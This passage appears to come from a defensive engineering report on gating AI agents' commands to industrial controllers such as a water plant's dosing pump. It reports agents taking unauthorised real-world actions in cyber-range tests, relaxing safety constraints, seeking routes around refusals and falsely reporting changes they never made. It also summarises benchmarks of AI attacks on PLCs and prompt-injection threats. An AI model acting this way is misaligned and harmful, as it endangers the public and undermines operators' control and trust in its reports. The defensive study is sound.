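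AISI tests models' hacking skills on simulated networks called cyber ranges. In July 2026, it ran seven models on two ranges, for 122 runs in all, with open internet access. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK AI Tests Trigger Real-World Cyber Actions* reported that agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Seventeen of the 19 actions involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious incident, an agent tried to insert harmful code into open-source software, though no attacker had told it to. According to DataCentreNews UK, AISI said the agent had persistently pursued its assigned objective and explored routes its operators had not intended. In September, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did similar things in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

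A dosing agent's task is much tamer than the hacking task those agents were given, but an agent trying to raise the pH might still look for a way around a gate that refuses its command. It might use a forgotten maintenance account, or file a ticket asking a technician to enter the value. The rule that every command must go through the gate therefore has to hold against the AI as well as against intruders.

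### Eight failures predicted for grid agents

Zhang and colleagues treat the work of a grid's dispatchers as a loop in which they take a goal, gather information, pose a problem, run tools, carry out the plan, delegate parts of it and remember what worked. Grid rules authorise single actions, such as one switching order, and set the boundaries in advance, whereas an agent receives a goal and chooses its own actions. They derive eight failure modes from this mismatch. The examples in the table are illustrative.

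| Stage | Predicted failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The agent carries data across security zones, and is more useful the more it does so | It combines relay settings with office emails |
| Gathering information | Text becomes a control channel | A line in a ticket changes a switching plan |
| Posing the problem | The agent relaxes a constraint when the problem has no solution | It lets a power line carry 5% more than its limit |
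| Running tools | The agent picks a simulation that does not match the real grid | It uses a quick model that ignores voltage |
| Carrying out the plan | The final state is safe but a step on the way is not | It opens one line before closing its substitute |
| Delegating | Two parties count on the same physical resource | It promises one battery's reserve twice |
| Remembering | Habits form that nobody approved, and no alarm sounds | A temporary workaround becomes routine |
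| Remembering | The agent earns autonomy in normal conditions and needs it in rare ones | After a mild year, it meets its first ice storm |

Relaxing a constraint is the most troubling of these for a gate. Suppose a storm changes the river, and the AI calculates that the caustic pump must go from 20 to 30 litres an hour within half an hour to keep the pH above its minimum. The envelope lets the rate rise by only 2 litres an hour every 15 minutes, so the pump can reach 22 at once, 24 after 15 minutes and 26 after 30. No schedule satisfies every constraint. An ordinary optimiser reports no solution, and a person decides which constraint to relax.

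An agent can rewrite the problem instead. If it drops the limit on step size and requests 30 straight away, the gate rejects the command because it has its own copy of the envelope. But if the agent lowers the minimum pH, it can settle for 24, every command passes, and the water leaves the plant more corrosive than anyone agreed to. Zhang and colleagues describe this as exercising an authority that nobody granted. A later check may also miss the change if it compares the plan with the rewritten problem. The reinforcement-learning algorithm on ENEOS's distillation column could choose a bad valve position, but it could not change the limits by which engineers would judge that position.

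Zhang and colleagues want operators to list in advance which constraints an agent may relax, and they want a separate layer to veto any other change to the problem.

All eight failures are predictions. Such agents are still rare in the energy sector, and Zhang and colleagues note that the few prototypes run on simulators. Xia's experiments give some early support to the entry on text as a control channel. The argument rests on the assumption that a company must hand over the whole loop for an agent to be worth having, but ENEOS handed over two valves and found that useful. An agent with no lasting memory will not form habits, so a company can avoid some of these failures by giving its agent less to do.

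### How far AI helps attackers

The intruders in Ukraine spent months inside the companies' networks before they opened a breaker. Attacks on equipment have generally needed people who know both the controllers and the process, and few people do.

In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much of that work an AI agent can do alone. They connected four commercial PLCs from different makers to four simulated processes, such as holding a tank's level or a temperature. The agent received the PLC's network address, a description of the process, a harmful goal and some live feedback. It had to work out how to communicate with the controller and which stored values mattered, within a limit of 100 actions and one hour. A run counted as a success only if the harmful state lasted 30 seconds, as determined by fixed rules applied to the recorded data rather than by an AI judge.

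Across five models, the agents succeeded in 75 of 240 runs (31%). GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs. It succeeded at least once on all 16 combinations of controller and process, but in all three attempts on only nine. The other four models each succeeded in 5 to 15 runs.

Most failures came at two points. In 98 runs the agent never read any usable data from the controller, and in 62 it changed a value that mattered but could not sustain the harmful state. Of the 142 runs that read data, 137 went on to change something in the industrial process. When Zhou and colleagues gave the agents a software controller with one common protocol, all 60 runs did so. They conclude that an unfamiliar protocol slows an attacker but should not count as protection.

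More data about the process also helped the agents. With extra readings, those that had changed a relevant value reached their goal 64% of the time, up from 44%. Plant data pooled on the business network could help an intruder in the same way.

Some of the harmful states fell just short of triggering the automatic protection. The attacker's goal was to get the tank to 85% full or more, while forced recovery started at 90%. An envelope can have the same gap, because it limits extreme values and a harmful state may not involve any extreme values.

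These results come from a laboratory where the processes were simulated, no operator intervened, and the researchers had deliberately left the controllers open to changes. In a real plant, the agent would first have to reach the PLC. But models newer than GPT 5.5 are already in use, so current success rates are probably higher.

AISI's industrial range, "Cooling Tower", covers more of the route. In May 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. In July, Anthropic published the latest results, AISI's findings on Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 reached at most three of the five intermediate targets and did not complete the range. Mythos Preview was still the only model to have completed it. AISI drew "no strong conclusion" about Opus 5's ability to attack OT on its own. On a simulated office network, Opus 5 succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts.

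By these tests, industrial networks are still much harder for AI to attack than office networks. That difficulty gives plants limited protection, because attackers often reach the plant through the office network, as they did in Ukraine. AISI's test ranges have no active defenders, so the scores overstate how well the models would do against a defended network. But AISI thinks a larger computing budget would improve the scores, and Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.1, which substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests Anthropic reports.

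Suppliers block many harmful requests in their public models. An attacker can avoid those filters by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. AISI found that the leading open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier on cyber tasks, but cautioned that open-weight models may not repeat Mythos Preview's recent jump.

Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models, during security tests, gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems rather than practice targets. One of the incidents occurred in January 2026. Anthropic found three of the four by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. All four were accidents, and none was an attack on a plant.

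Most exposed plants also face more immediate threats than AI. The attackers in Poland reached the heat plant's controller through a default password, and trying a default password does not require an advanced model.

### When refusal is what the attacker wants

Attackers can also exploit a fail-closed gate by making it refuse valid commands. Corrupting a valid command, or the evidence behind it, is usually easier than forging one.

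In Zhan and colleagues' home-automation system, an agent could not tell obviously forged messages from genuine ones, so it treated the whole channel as compromised and refused its operators' commands. A person had to restore trust through a separate messaging app. In Xia's simulation, one switch recorded in the wrong position caused the gate to reject every safe request until somebody corrected the record. A wrong entry for a capacitor bank, which raises the voltage, caused the gate to reject 57% of safe requests. Xia treated these as accidental errors, but an attacker who could edit the records would get the same result. Criminals stopped the Colonial pipeline without having to reach it, because the company shut it down itself.

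How much an attacker gains by blocking the AI depends mainly on the fallback. If the PLC keeps the ratio of caustic to water constant after a refusal, a week-long block makes the waterworks slightly less efficient, but if a refusal stops the pump, the pipes can start to corrode. The cautious sequence described earlier is also vulnerable because the PLC stops the pump when its own pH probe disagrees with the safety system's, so an attacker who can falsify one probe's reading can stop the dosing. A third probe would let the PLC reject a false reading by majority vote, but the waterworks would have another instrument to maintain.

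The gate should also reject any command that fails its checks but keep accepting valid commands from the same sender. Many office systems lock an account after several failed logins. If the gate did the same, an attacker could lock out the AI by sending a few bad commands in its name. Engineers also have to restrict which machines can contact the gate, because a flood of junk messages could delay good commands until they are too old to accept.

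An attacker's choice of timing is harder to defend against. The earlier rule, to refuse a command when the chance of harm exceeds R / (R + D), assumes that R, the damage from refusing a good command, is fixed. But R varies, and an attacker can wait for the day when it is largest. A storm that makes R 33 times larger would raise the threshold in the earlier caustic example from 1% to 25%. A designer should therefore calculate R for the worst day the gate will be in use, or take the gated commands out of service on such days. An attacker could likewise pick a windy day for the next attempt on wind farms like those in Poland.

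Repeated refusals may also wear down the staff. After a month of blocked commands, someone may switch off the gate to get work done, which may be what the attacker intended.

The table assumes a gate on the AI's route into the control network, with the envelope from the water plant.

| Threat | Entry point | Possible physical effect | Would a gate stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder uses an operator's session | Workstation inside the control network | Breakers open, customers lose power | No, the commands never reach the gate |
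| Planted text steers the AI | Tickets, logs, emails, manuals | Wrong dose or switching order | Partly: it blocks values outside the envelope, but not plausible ones or advice that an operator carries out by hand |
| False readings steer the AI | Sensors, telemetry, equipment records | Overdose or excess voltage that looks normal | Only with evidence from a separate source |
| Outsider borrows the AI's credentials | Chat, tickets, messages between agents | Unauthorised change to the pump rate | Partly: it limits the change, but needs the requester's identity to refuse it |
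| Thief copies pooled plant data | Data store on the business network | None at first; a better-prepared attack later | No |
| Model drifts or the supplier changes it | Training data, updates, cloud fallback | Dose slowly gets worse | Only once a value leaves the envelope |
| Agent relaxes a constraint | The agent's own planning | Corrosive water, overloaded line | Yes for limits that the gate holds itself; otherwise no |
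| Agent looks for a way around a refusal | Forgotten accounts, requests to staff | Change that nobody authorised | Only if no other route exists |
| AI-run attack on a PLC | Any network path to the controller | Overfull tank, overheating | Only if that path runs through the gate |
| Attacker provokes refusals | Forged messages, false records, floods of traffic | Lost efficiency, or a shutdown if that is the fallback | No, the gate's refusal is the attack |

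## How a gate at the boundary decides whether a command may pass

A gate can stop a bad command only if the command has to go through it. Computer scientists worked out what this takes in the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, described a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do. The mechanism that does the checking has to meet three requirements:

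1. Nobody can tamper with it.
2. Every request goes through it.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system of the time, failed all three requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory but suspended this check while the operating system worked on the user's behalf. Anderson reasoned that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security mechanism, so it must also be tamper-proof and small. GCOS III had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and several test break-ins had succeeded.

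For the water plant, the requirements mean the AI has no account on the gate's computer, no other connection from the business network reaches the PLC, and the gate's rules fit on a few pages. A language model would make a poor gate because nobody can test its response to every possible input.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) applies the reference monitor to AI agents. The model requests an action, choosing its type from a finite list, and an ordinary program allows or denies it. The paper proves that no output from the model can make a denied action run if the program is correct and every action goes through it. The conclusion follows almost directly from those assumptions, and the hard part is making them true. The proof doesn't cover harmful actions that the program allows, or cases where a correct program receives false readings, as the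 gate did in Xia's simulation.

Anderson's concept does not cover identifying users or protecting communications, and it assumes that the hardware works. A plant's gate has to identify users, protect communications and handle hardware faults, because its commands arrive over a network from another building.

### Pass only if every check returns true

The gate has a fixed list of required checks, and each check returns true, false or unknown. "False" means the evidence shows that the command breaks a rule. "Unknown" means the gate can't tell, because data are missing, out of date or contradictory, or because the check itself crashed. The rule is:

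**The command passes only if every required check returns true before the deadline. Otherwise the gate refuses it.**

A check that is still running at the deadline counts as unknown. The gate refuses the command if a check is false or unknown, but it should log the two differently, since a false result points to a problem with the command and an unknown one points to a problem with a sensor, a network link or the gate.

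*Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar rule for AI agents that edit engineering designs. Work is rejected if it has a confirmed violation, and is put on hold if a fact is missing but no violation is confirmed. A design file can wait until somebody supplies the fact. A pump command would go out of date while it waited, so the gate refuses it and the AI has to send a new one based on current readings. Gates that simulate a command's effects before allowing it need the same rule. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026), the gate blocks the command if the simulation fails to produce an answer.

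Programmers can break the rule by accident. In the arithmetic most computers use, a missing number often appears as a special value called NaN ("not a number"), and any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false. For example, a gate may be meant to allow more caustic only while the pH is at or below 8.5. Code that refuses the command only if the pH is above 8.5 will let it through when the pH is NaN, whereas code that passes the command only if the pH is at or below 8.5 will stop it.

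The rule also blocks some good commands. If each of six checks independently fails to return true for 1% of good commands, the gate refuses about 6% of them. An AI that sends a command every 15 minutes would have five or six good ones refused each day, which is enough to annoy the staff. The remedy is to make the checks more reliable, with spare sensors and better clocks, rather than optional, because each optional check makes it easier for a bad command to pass.

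### The checks in order

A command passes only if every check returns true, so the order of the checks doesn't change the result, but it does affect how well the gate handles junk traffic and delay. The gate first runs the checks on the message that need little computation, so that it does little work on forged traffic. It runs checks that depend on the state of the plant last, because their results go out of date fastest.

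The gate first checks who sent the command and on whose authority. A digital signature can prove that the command came from the AI's account and that nobody changed it on the way. The gate then looks up what that account may do. The AI's account may only change one pump's rate. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) recommends permissions that are narrow, expire after a set time and can be revoked. If the AI acts on someone else's request, the command should also name that person. Otherwise, a contractor who files a ticket could act with the AI's authority. If the gate can't reach the server that lists revoked credentials, this check returns "unknown".

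The gate next checks the command's form and target. In *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills*, dos Reis and Dravid (2026) built a server that checks an AI's requests before contacting an electron microscope. The server rejects unknown fields, wrong data types and impossible values, such as a 95-degree sample tilt. They tested it only on a simulator, and they call the result "bounded execution", not safety, because a well-formed request can still do damage. The water plant's gate accepts one target, the caustic pump's setpoint, and requires the unit with the number so that nobody mistakes gallons for litres.

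In an experiment on real equipment, the list of permitted targets blocked more commands than all the other checks combined. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let language models change setpoints on a South Korean test plant that dries air for industrial use. Every command went through one software layer that checked the target, the range, whether a person had recently intervened, and limits on the size and pace of changes. The researchers gave the agents a goal, such as warming a chamber by 0.6 °C, but did not tell them which setpoint they were allowed to change. In 14 runs, the agents sent 61 commands and the layer blocked 25. Fifteen named a forbidden setpoint, nine exceeded the limit on cumulative change, and one was too large a step.

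Eleven of the forbidden commands were for the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's documentation advises adjusting together with the supply-air temperature. The agents were using what they knew about the plant to try to adjust everything that seemed related to the goal, and were not malfunctioning or under attack. Despite the refusals, they brought the temperature or humidity into the target band in 12 of the 14 runs.

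The gate then checks that the command is fresh. The AI puts the time of issue inside the signed message, and the gate refuses the command if it is too old. It also refuses a command dated in the future, which means one of the clocks is wrong. An attacker could still record a valid command and send it again within the permitted time, so each command also carries a number, and the gate refuses any command whose number isn't higher than the last one it accepted.

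After checking freshness, the gate checks the envelope by comparing the requested rate with the permitted range, and the step with the limit of 2 litres an hour every 15 minutes. It has to measure the step from the current setpoint in the PLC, because the AI's copy may be out of date. If an operator has just lowered the rate from 20 to 15 litres an hour, a request for 22 is a step of 7, not 2.

*Agent Operating Systems* warns that checking each action separately can't stop a harmful series of permitted actions. Joo and Kim's layer handles the simplest case by limiting cumulative change. The water plant could allow the AI to move the rate at most 6 litres an hour from the last value an operator set. If the operator had set 20, a series of increases would then stop at 26, even though the range extends to 30.

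The envelope may also depend on what the process is doing. Zhou and colleagues propose that controllers reject changes that conflict with the operating mode or the current state of the process. Their laboratory PLCs had no such protection, and nearly every agent that could read a controller could also write to it. The water plant's gate allows an increase in caustic only if a recent pH reading is at or below 8.5.

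The last check is whether somebody at the plant has priority. If an operator has taken over the pump, or a technician is working on it, the gate refuses the AI's commands. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026), from the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray research facility near Chicago, recommends a lock that only one user or program can hold at a time. Operators can revoke it, and it expires if the program that holds it crashes. A lock that protects a technician shouldn't expire by itself, since the technician may be taking longer than planned.

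### Sending the command and checking the result

The gate must send exactly the command it checked, and it should finish with one command before it checks the next. Suppose the pump is at 20 and two commands arrive together, one for 22 and one for 18. Each is a permitted step from 20. If the gate checks both and then sends both, the pump goes from 22 to 18, a step of 4.

After writing the setpoint, the gate reads it back from the PLC. A matching value shows that the PLC stored the number, and the flow meter shows whether the pump responded. If the PLC doesn't answer, the command may still have arrived and only the reply been lost. Du and colleagues advise finding out what happened before sending a command again. Commands should also state the target rate, such as "set 22", so that sending one twice does no harm. If the rate is 20, sending "increase by 2" twice would raise it to 24 instead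 of 22.

The gate logs every command, passed or blocked, with the result of each check. The log matters because an AI's own account of its actions can be false. In one of Joo and Kim's runs, the agent sent no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes while it reported five setpoint changes, including four with values it said it had read back. When it noticed that the setpoint hadn't moved, it blamed the plant. In at least four of the 14 runs, agents reported changes they had not made.

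Designers must also decide how much to tell the sender about a refusal. Joo and Kim's agents learned their limits from the refusals. In one run, the layer blocked a change to the drying rotor, and ten seconds later the agent correctly changed the humidity setpoint. The same messages would help an intruder work out the limits. The gate could return a short reason, such as "step too large", and keep the exact limits and readings in a log that the AI can't open.

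### Four commands for the caustic pump

Suppose the gate must decide within two seconds, a command expires after 60 seconds, and a pH reading counts as recent for two minutes. The pump starts the morning at 20 litres an hour, and the AI requests four changes.

| Check | 10:00, set 22 | 10:20, set 26 | 10:40, set 24 (arrives 10:50) | 11:20, set 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender and authority | True | True | True | True |
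| Form and target | True | True | True | True |
| Fresh | True | True | False: 10 minutes old | True |
| Value and step | True | False: step of 4 | True | True |
| No local priority | True | True | True | True |
| Recent pH at or below 8.5 | True | True | True | Unknown: reading 25 minutes old |
| Result | Passes | Refused | Refused | Refused |

The pump goes to 22 after the first command and stays there for the rest of the morning unless the PLC's fallback or an operator changes it.

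A network fault delayed the command from 10:40. Its value was acceptable and it might have done no harm, but a delayed command can arrive after its replacement and override it. Refusing a delayed command disrupts the plant little because the AI can send a new one at once.

The 11:20 command is the hardest to refuse because nothing about it looks wrong. The link to the pH probe failed at 10:55, but the historian still shows the last reading, a normal 7.9. The AI may be right that the water needs more caustic, but the gate refuses the command because the current pH is unknown. It records "unknown" in the log, so a technician checks the probe's link instead of the AI.

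### How gates come to fail open

Most gates that fail open do so because somebody wanted to keep the plant running. A programmer may decide that a command should proceed if the gate hasn't answered within two seconds. This keeps a slow server from holding up production, but it also lets an attacker get any command through by overloading the gate.

A crash can have the same effect. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which describes a gate for robots controlled by language models, warns against a controller that executes the model's raw command because the authorisation software has crashed. The gate has to be on the only route to the motors, so that commands stop when it stops. For emergencies, *AuthGuard-R* allows a small set of actions approved in advance, such as stopping motion or releasing a dangerous force, under a separate policy with narrow conditions. Keeping that set small removes a common excuse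 for a general bypass.

Reusing a cached approval saves time, but the approval may be out of date. If the gate caches its approval of a 24-litre dose for an hour, it will keep accepting that dose even if the pH rises or someone revokes the AI's credentials within the hour. Du and colleagues state that an agent's memory of an approval must not replace the authorisation record. A gate can safely cache data that rarely changes, such as the list of valid targets, if it also checks that its copy is current.

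Bypass accounts usually belong to suppliers or maintenance staff who need to work when the gate is down. By Anderson's reasoning, each exempt account becomes part of the gate, along with every laptop and password that gives access to it. A plant that needs such an account can keep it disabled except during a single job, and raise an alarm while it is active.

A second write path lets commands bypass the gate. An engineer may create one by leaving PLC programming software on an office computer, or a supplier may do so by installing a modem. In the Polish attack, the second path was a router's administration page that no rule covered. *Agent Operating Systems* says that the operating system and the network must enforce the single route, so that it doesn't depend on everyone agreeing to use it. The simplest test is for an engineer to try writing to the PLC from the AI's computer without going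 through the gate.

The least obvious failure occurs when a gate restarts and loads an empty rules file. It then passes every command and reports no errors, because "every check returned true" holds when there are no checks. Wang and colleagues found missing mandatory checks in their own prototypes. The gate should compare the checks it has loaded with a separate, signed list of the ones it needs, and refuse all commands until they match. Staff can then send a command that the gate must refuse, such as a pump rate of 100, on a test channel with no pump attached.

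A restart can also erase the gate's memory of recent changes. An AI that raised the rate a minute earlier could then raise it again. The gate should recover the time of the last change from its log, or wait 15 minutes before it passes any command.

### Older forms of the same idea

Engineers designed control systems to refuse doubtful commands long before AI. Many grid operators use select-before-operate, which splits a command into two messages. In DNP3, a protocol common in electricity and water systems, the "select" message chooses an output without acting on it, and the "operate" message then triggers the action, according to Elipse Software's *DNP 3.0 Master Driver*. The remote unit can check that both messages name the same breaker, so a garbled message or an operator's slip is less likely to open the wrong one. Under IEC 61850, the international standard for substation communication,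 selecting an output also stops other devices from operating it while it is selected, as Schneider Electric's *Control Models* explains.

The selection expires after a time limit set by the remote unit, according to AVEVA's *SELECT and OPERATE* (2021). Sweden's grid operator, Svenska kraftnät (2022), sets the limit at 20 seconds in its technical guideline and aims to have only one point selected in a station at a time.

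Select-before-operate protects against mistakes and conflicting commands but does little against an intruder. The intruders in Ukraine in 2015 worked through the operators' own control software, which sends both the select and operate messages for anyone using it.

Time tags let a station detect delayed commands. IEC's *Telecontrol equipment and systems* (2000) adapted an older protocol to store-and-forward networks, where delays vary with traffic. Some of its commands, including setpoint changes, carry the time they were issued. Svenska kraftnät requires stations to check this time and not execute commands that are too late or too early. The default limit is 30 seconds, adjustable from 1 to 60 because link speeds vary. All stations use the same time zone without summer time, so a clock change doesn't make every command look an hour old.

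A late command gets no reply under the Swedish rules, although Svenska kraftnät recommends counting late commands. Without that count, staff would have trouble telling a slow network from one that has failed. The time tag does not authenticate the sender. The IEC standard leaves security out of its scope, so a forger can write the current time in the tag.

Local/remote switches determine which location's commands have priority. Corna and Oliveira (2025), in *Benefits of Implementing Control Authority in Substation Automation Systems*, tested them on equipment made by their employer, Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories. When they set a breaker's controller to accept commands only from its own bay, the part of the substation around that breaker, it executed those commands and blocked commands from the substation's control room and the remote control centre. A physical key beside the breaker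 can block all network commands, but a person at the breaker can always operate it by hand.

Each IEC 61850 command also carries a code that distinguishes a human operator from an automatic system at each level. A substation could use this code to treat an AI's commands differently from an operator's. But the sending software fills in the code, so a misconfigured AI or an attacker can send commands labelled as human. The gate should set the code itself after verifying the signature.

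Interlocks block commands that conflict with the state of other equipment. A typical one prevents anyone from closing an earthing switch, which connects a line to the ground for safe work, while the line is live. Interlocks can consist of mechanical parts, wiring or software, and they apply to everyone, including the most senior operator.

Together, these devices perform most of the gate's checks. Elipse Software's list of reasons for refusing a command under IEC 61850 includes an exceeded step limit, an interlock, the switching hierarchy and an expired time limit. The main check missing is proof of who sent the command. For decades, engineers could assume that anyone able to send one was already inside the site's fence.

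### Where to put the gate

The gate could run in the agent's own software, in the buffer network between business and control systems, in a gateway at the edge of the control network, or in the PLC. A gate closer to the pump has fewer ways around it, but it tends to have less information about who sent the command.

| Place | What it does well | What gets around it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent software | Catches mistakes early and tells the AI why | Any other program, or code that the AI writes and runs itself |
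| Buffer network | Verifies senders and keeps office computers away from the control network | Any connection that skips the buffer network, such as a supplier's modem |
| Control gateway | Makes all the checks, using live plant data | Computers already inside the control network |
| PLC | Limits the final value, whoever sent it | Reprogramming the PLC, or working the pump by hand |

Checks in the agent's software are useful but can't be the gate, because an AI that can write code may be able to open its own connection. Du and colleagues therefore prefer a gateway between the agent's computer and the control system. The gateway lets the agent read selected values and write only to the channels its task requires, whichever program the agent runs. They also want the agent's tools to check commands, as a second layer.

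Their gateway can be bypassed by programs inside the control network, which can command the equipment directly, and a water plant would have the same gap. The gateway can't stop two of these programs from moving the same motor at once unless the equipment's own controls enforce the lock.

The PLC closes much of that gap because every electronic command to the pump goes through it. A few lines of PLC code can keep the rate within the permitted range, whatever the command. But many older PLCs can't verify a signature, and a PLC may be unable to distinguish a setpoint chosen by a person from one chosen by an AI when both come from the SCADA server.

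The water plant can spread the checks across three devices. A relay in the buffer network receives the AI's commands and discards any without a valid signature. The gateway, which is the gate proper, makes all six checks. The PLC enforces the range and the step limit again. The extra layers help only if a single mistake can't defeat all of them. If engineers copy a wrong maximum from the same data sheet into both the gateway and the PLC, the PLC's check won't catch the error.

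### One-way gateways

A plant can also block all commands at the boundary with a one-way gateway, or data diode. The gateway typically has a light source on the plant side and a light detector on the business side, joined by an optical fibre. Because the business side has no light source, nothing can travel back, whatever the software does.

Ordinary network connections need replies, so a computer on each side imitates the missing end of the connection. The one inside the plant collects readings and transmits them, and the one outside rebuilds a copy of the historian for business systems to use. The sender gets no confirmation that a reading arrived, so it may send everything more than once.

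A diode meets Anderson's requirements better than any software gate can. Nobody can reconfigure the fibre remotely, every message on that connection must pass through it, and an inspector can understand how it works in a few minutes. It has no rules to load, no cached approvals and no timeout that could let a command through. It can still be installed backwards or bypassed through a forgotten two-way cable beside it.

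US nuclear plants are the best-known users of data diodes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Regulatory Guide 5.71, from 2010, describes a network with five security levels. The numbering is roughly the reverse of the Purdue model's, with the systems most important to safety at Level 4. Data may flow from Level 4 to Level 3 and from Level 3 to Level 2, but not back, and plants commonly use data diodes to enforce this. This design rules out the kind of two-way link that shut down the Hatch reactor in 2008. The guide describes one acceptable method, and a plant may propose another.

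A diode's strictness suits a nuclear plant, where trained operators are always on site and a bad command could do enormous damage. An unstaffed pumping station or wind farm needs commands from outside, which a diode would block. Even a staffed plant has to bring in software updates, often on portable drives. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, probably reached their isolated controllers through such a drive.

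An AI outside a diode can still influence the plant by giving advice. If the water plant's operator reads "set 26" on an office screen and types it into SCADA, the command has crossed the boundary by hand, with no signature, time stamp or step check at the boundary. The PLC's range and step limits are then the only automatic check before the pump changes speed.

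## Checking what a command would do to the physical process

A command can satisfy every fixed limit and still be dangerous. The water plant's envelope lets the AI raise the caustic pump's rate from 20 to 30 litres an hour in five steps, over about an hour. At normal flow, the higher rate produces one and a half times the normal caustic concentration, but on a night when the plant treats half as much water, it produces three times the normal concentration.

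The limit on cumulative change, 6 litres an hour from the operator's last value, would stop the rise at 26 litres an hour. At half flow, that would still produce 2.6 times the normal concentration. A lower ceiling would be safer at night, but on a hot day with one and a half times the normal flow, the plant needs 30 litres an hour to keep the concentration normal, so no single ceiling suits both conditions.

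The gate refuses a dose increase when a recent pH reading is above 8.5, but the reading lags behind the dose because the water has to mix and travel to the probe. The flow can also fall after the gate has allowed a command, and the concentration then rises without a new command for the gate to refuse.

### Limits that follow the process

Engineers can solve part of the problem by limiting the concentration instead of the pump rate. Suppose they allow at most twice the normal concentration, again an illustrative figure. The highest steady pump rate is then 40 litres an hour multiplied by the flow as a fraction of normal. At normal flow this limit is 40, so the envelope's ceiling of 30 applies first. At half flow the limit is 20, and at a quarter it is 10, the lowest rate in the envelope. Below a quarter of normal flow, every rate in the envelope is too high and the pump has to stop. An interlock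 in the PLC can do this by letting the pump run only while enough water flows past it.

In a better design, the AI sets the ratio of caustic to water and the PLC multiplies it by the measured flow, so the dose follows the flow between the AI's commands. The plant then depends more on the flow meter, because a wrong reading directly changes the dose.

The step limit could also depend on direction. When the flow halves, the right pump rate falls from 20 to 10 litres an hour, and with steps limited to 2 litres an hour every 15 minutes, the pump takes an hour to get there. An overdose injures people much faster than an underdose corrodes pipes, so the gate can allow larger steps down than up.

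Cumulative limits matter most in slow processes, where a sender can request another change before seeing much effect from the last one. On the air-drying plant where Joo and Kim tested language models, the chamber temperature responded to a new setpoint with a time constant of about three hours, while the test software prompted the agent every ten minutes. A 3 °C limit on the total setpoint change kept the agent from accumulating too many corrections. In one run, the agent kept requesting increases after reaching the limit, and five consecutive refusals ended the run. The limit also made the task harder, because it allowed the chamber to warm by only about 0.5 °C. The task asked for 0.6 °C, although anything above 0.3 °C counted as success.

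### Simulating the whole path

A check on only the final state misses any harm a command does on the way, as when a grid agent opens one line before closing its substitute. Harm can also become unavoidable before it happens, so a check on only the present state can miss it. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, therefore distinguish allowed states from safe ones. A car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour is in an allowed state because it has not hit anything, but the state is unsafe because no brakes could stop the car in time. If the car can slow down at a rate a and the wall is a distance s away, its state is safe only while its speed squared is at most 2 × a × s.

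In the water plant, the caustic already in the pipe is like the car's speed. Suppose water takes ten minutes to flow from the pump to the pH probe. A reading of 8.4 may be within limits while ten minutes' worth of overdosed water is on its way to the probe, and stopping the pump will not remove the caustic already in that water.

Simulation can catch this. In the method that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the software simulates the requested command for one step and then simulates the backup action that would follow if anything went wrong. It accepts the command on two conditions:

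1. Every point on the simulated path stays within the limits.
2. The path ends in a state where the backup can keep the process indefinitely.

The second condition is necessary because no simulation runs forever. The end state can be stopped for a car, or circling at a safe altitude for an aircraft.

When the AI requests 22 litres an hour, the water plant's gate could simulate 15 minutes at that rate, then several hours of the PLC's fallback, so that the check covers a link failure just after the command passes. If the fallback holds the rate at 22 all night, the gate has to reject the command whenever the water flow is forecast to fall too low for that rate. A fallback that holds the ratio of caustic to water would let the gate accept more commands with the same safety.

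Simulation takes time, and a quicker check may be enough. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) compares simulation with symbolic checks, which test whether the named valve exists and whether the plant's operating rules permit the next step. Symbolic checks need almost no computing time but do not account for dynamics. For example, a temperature target would pass even if the plant could not reach it because its cooling valve was already fully open. The tutorial recommends symbolic checks for choosing between operating modes, simulation for setpoints, and a staged combination when a recovery needs both. For slow changes, it also recommends monitoring that compares the real process with the prediction.

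### Refuse, correct or switch

When a check finds that a command is unsafe, the gate can refuse it, replace it with the nearest safe command, or hand control to a simpler system. Suppose the plant is at half flow, the pump is at 19 litres an hour and the AI requests 21. The request is within the range and the step limit, but it would give 2.1 times the normal concentration.

| Response | What the pump does | Main advantage | Main weakness |
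|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Stays at 19 | Sends nothing that nobody asked for | Leaves the concentration at 1.9 times normal |
| Correct | Goes to 20 | Gives the AI most of what it requested | Takes the plant right up to the limit |
| Switch | PLC takes over and returns to the normal ratio, 10 at this flow | Moves the plant away from the limit | Needs a backup that works, and a rule for returning control |

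The check can refuse a command because the PLC can keep using the old setpoint. An aircraft's control surfaces need some position at every instant, so ignoring a bad command means choosing another. Much of the theory of correcting and switching comes from vehicles for this reason, and it may not suit a pump.

### The Simplex architecture

Simplex is a standard design for switching between controllers. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes it as a software architecture for process control. An advanced controller, which nobody has been able to verify, normally runs the plant. A simple, certified controller stands by, and a certified decision module chooses between them.

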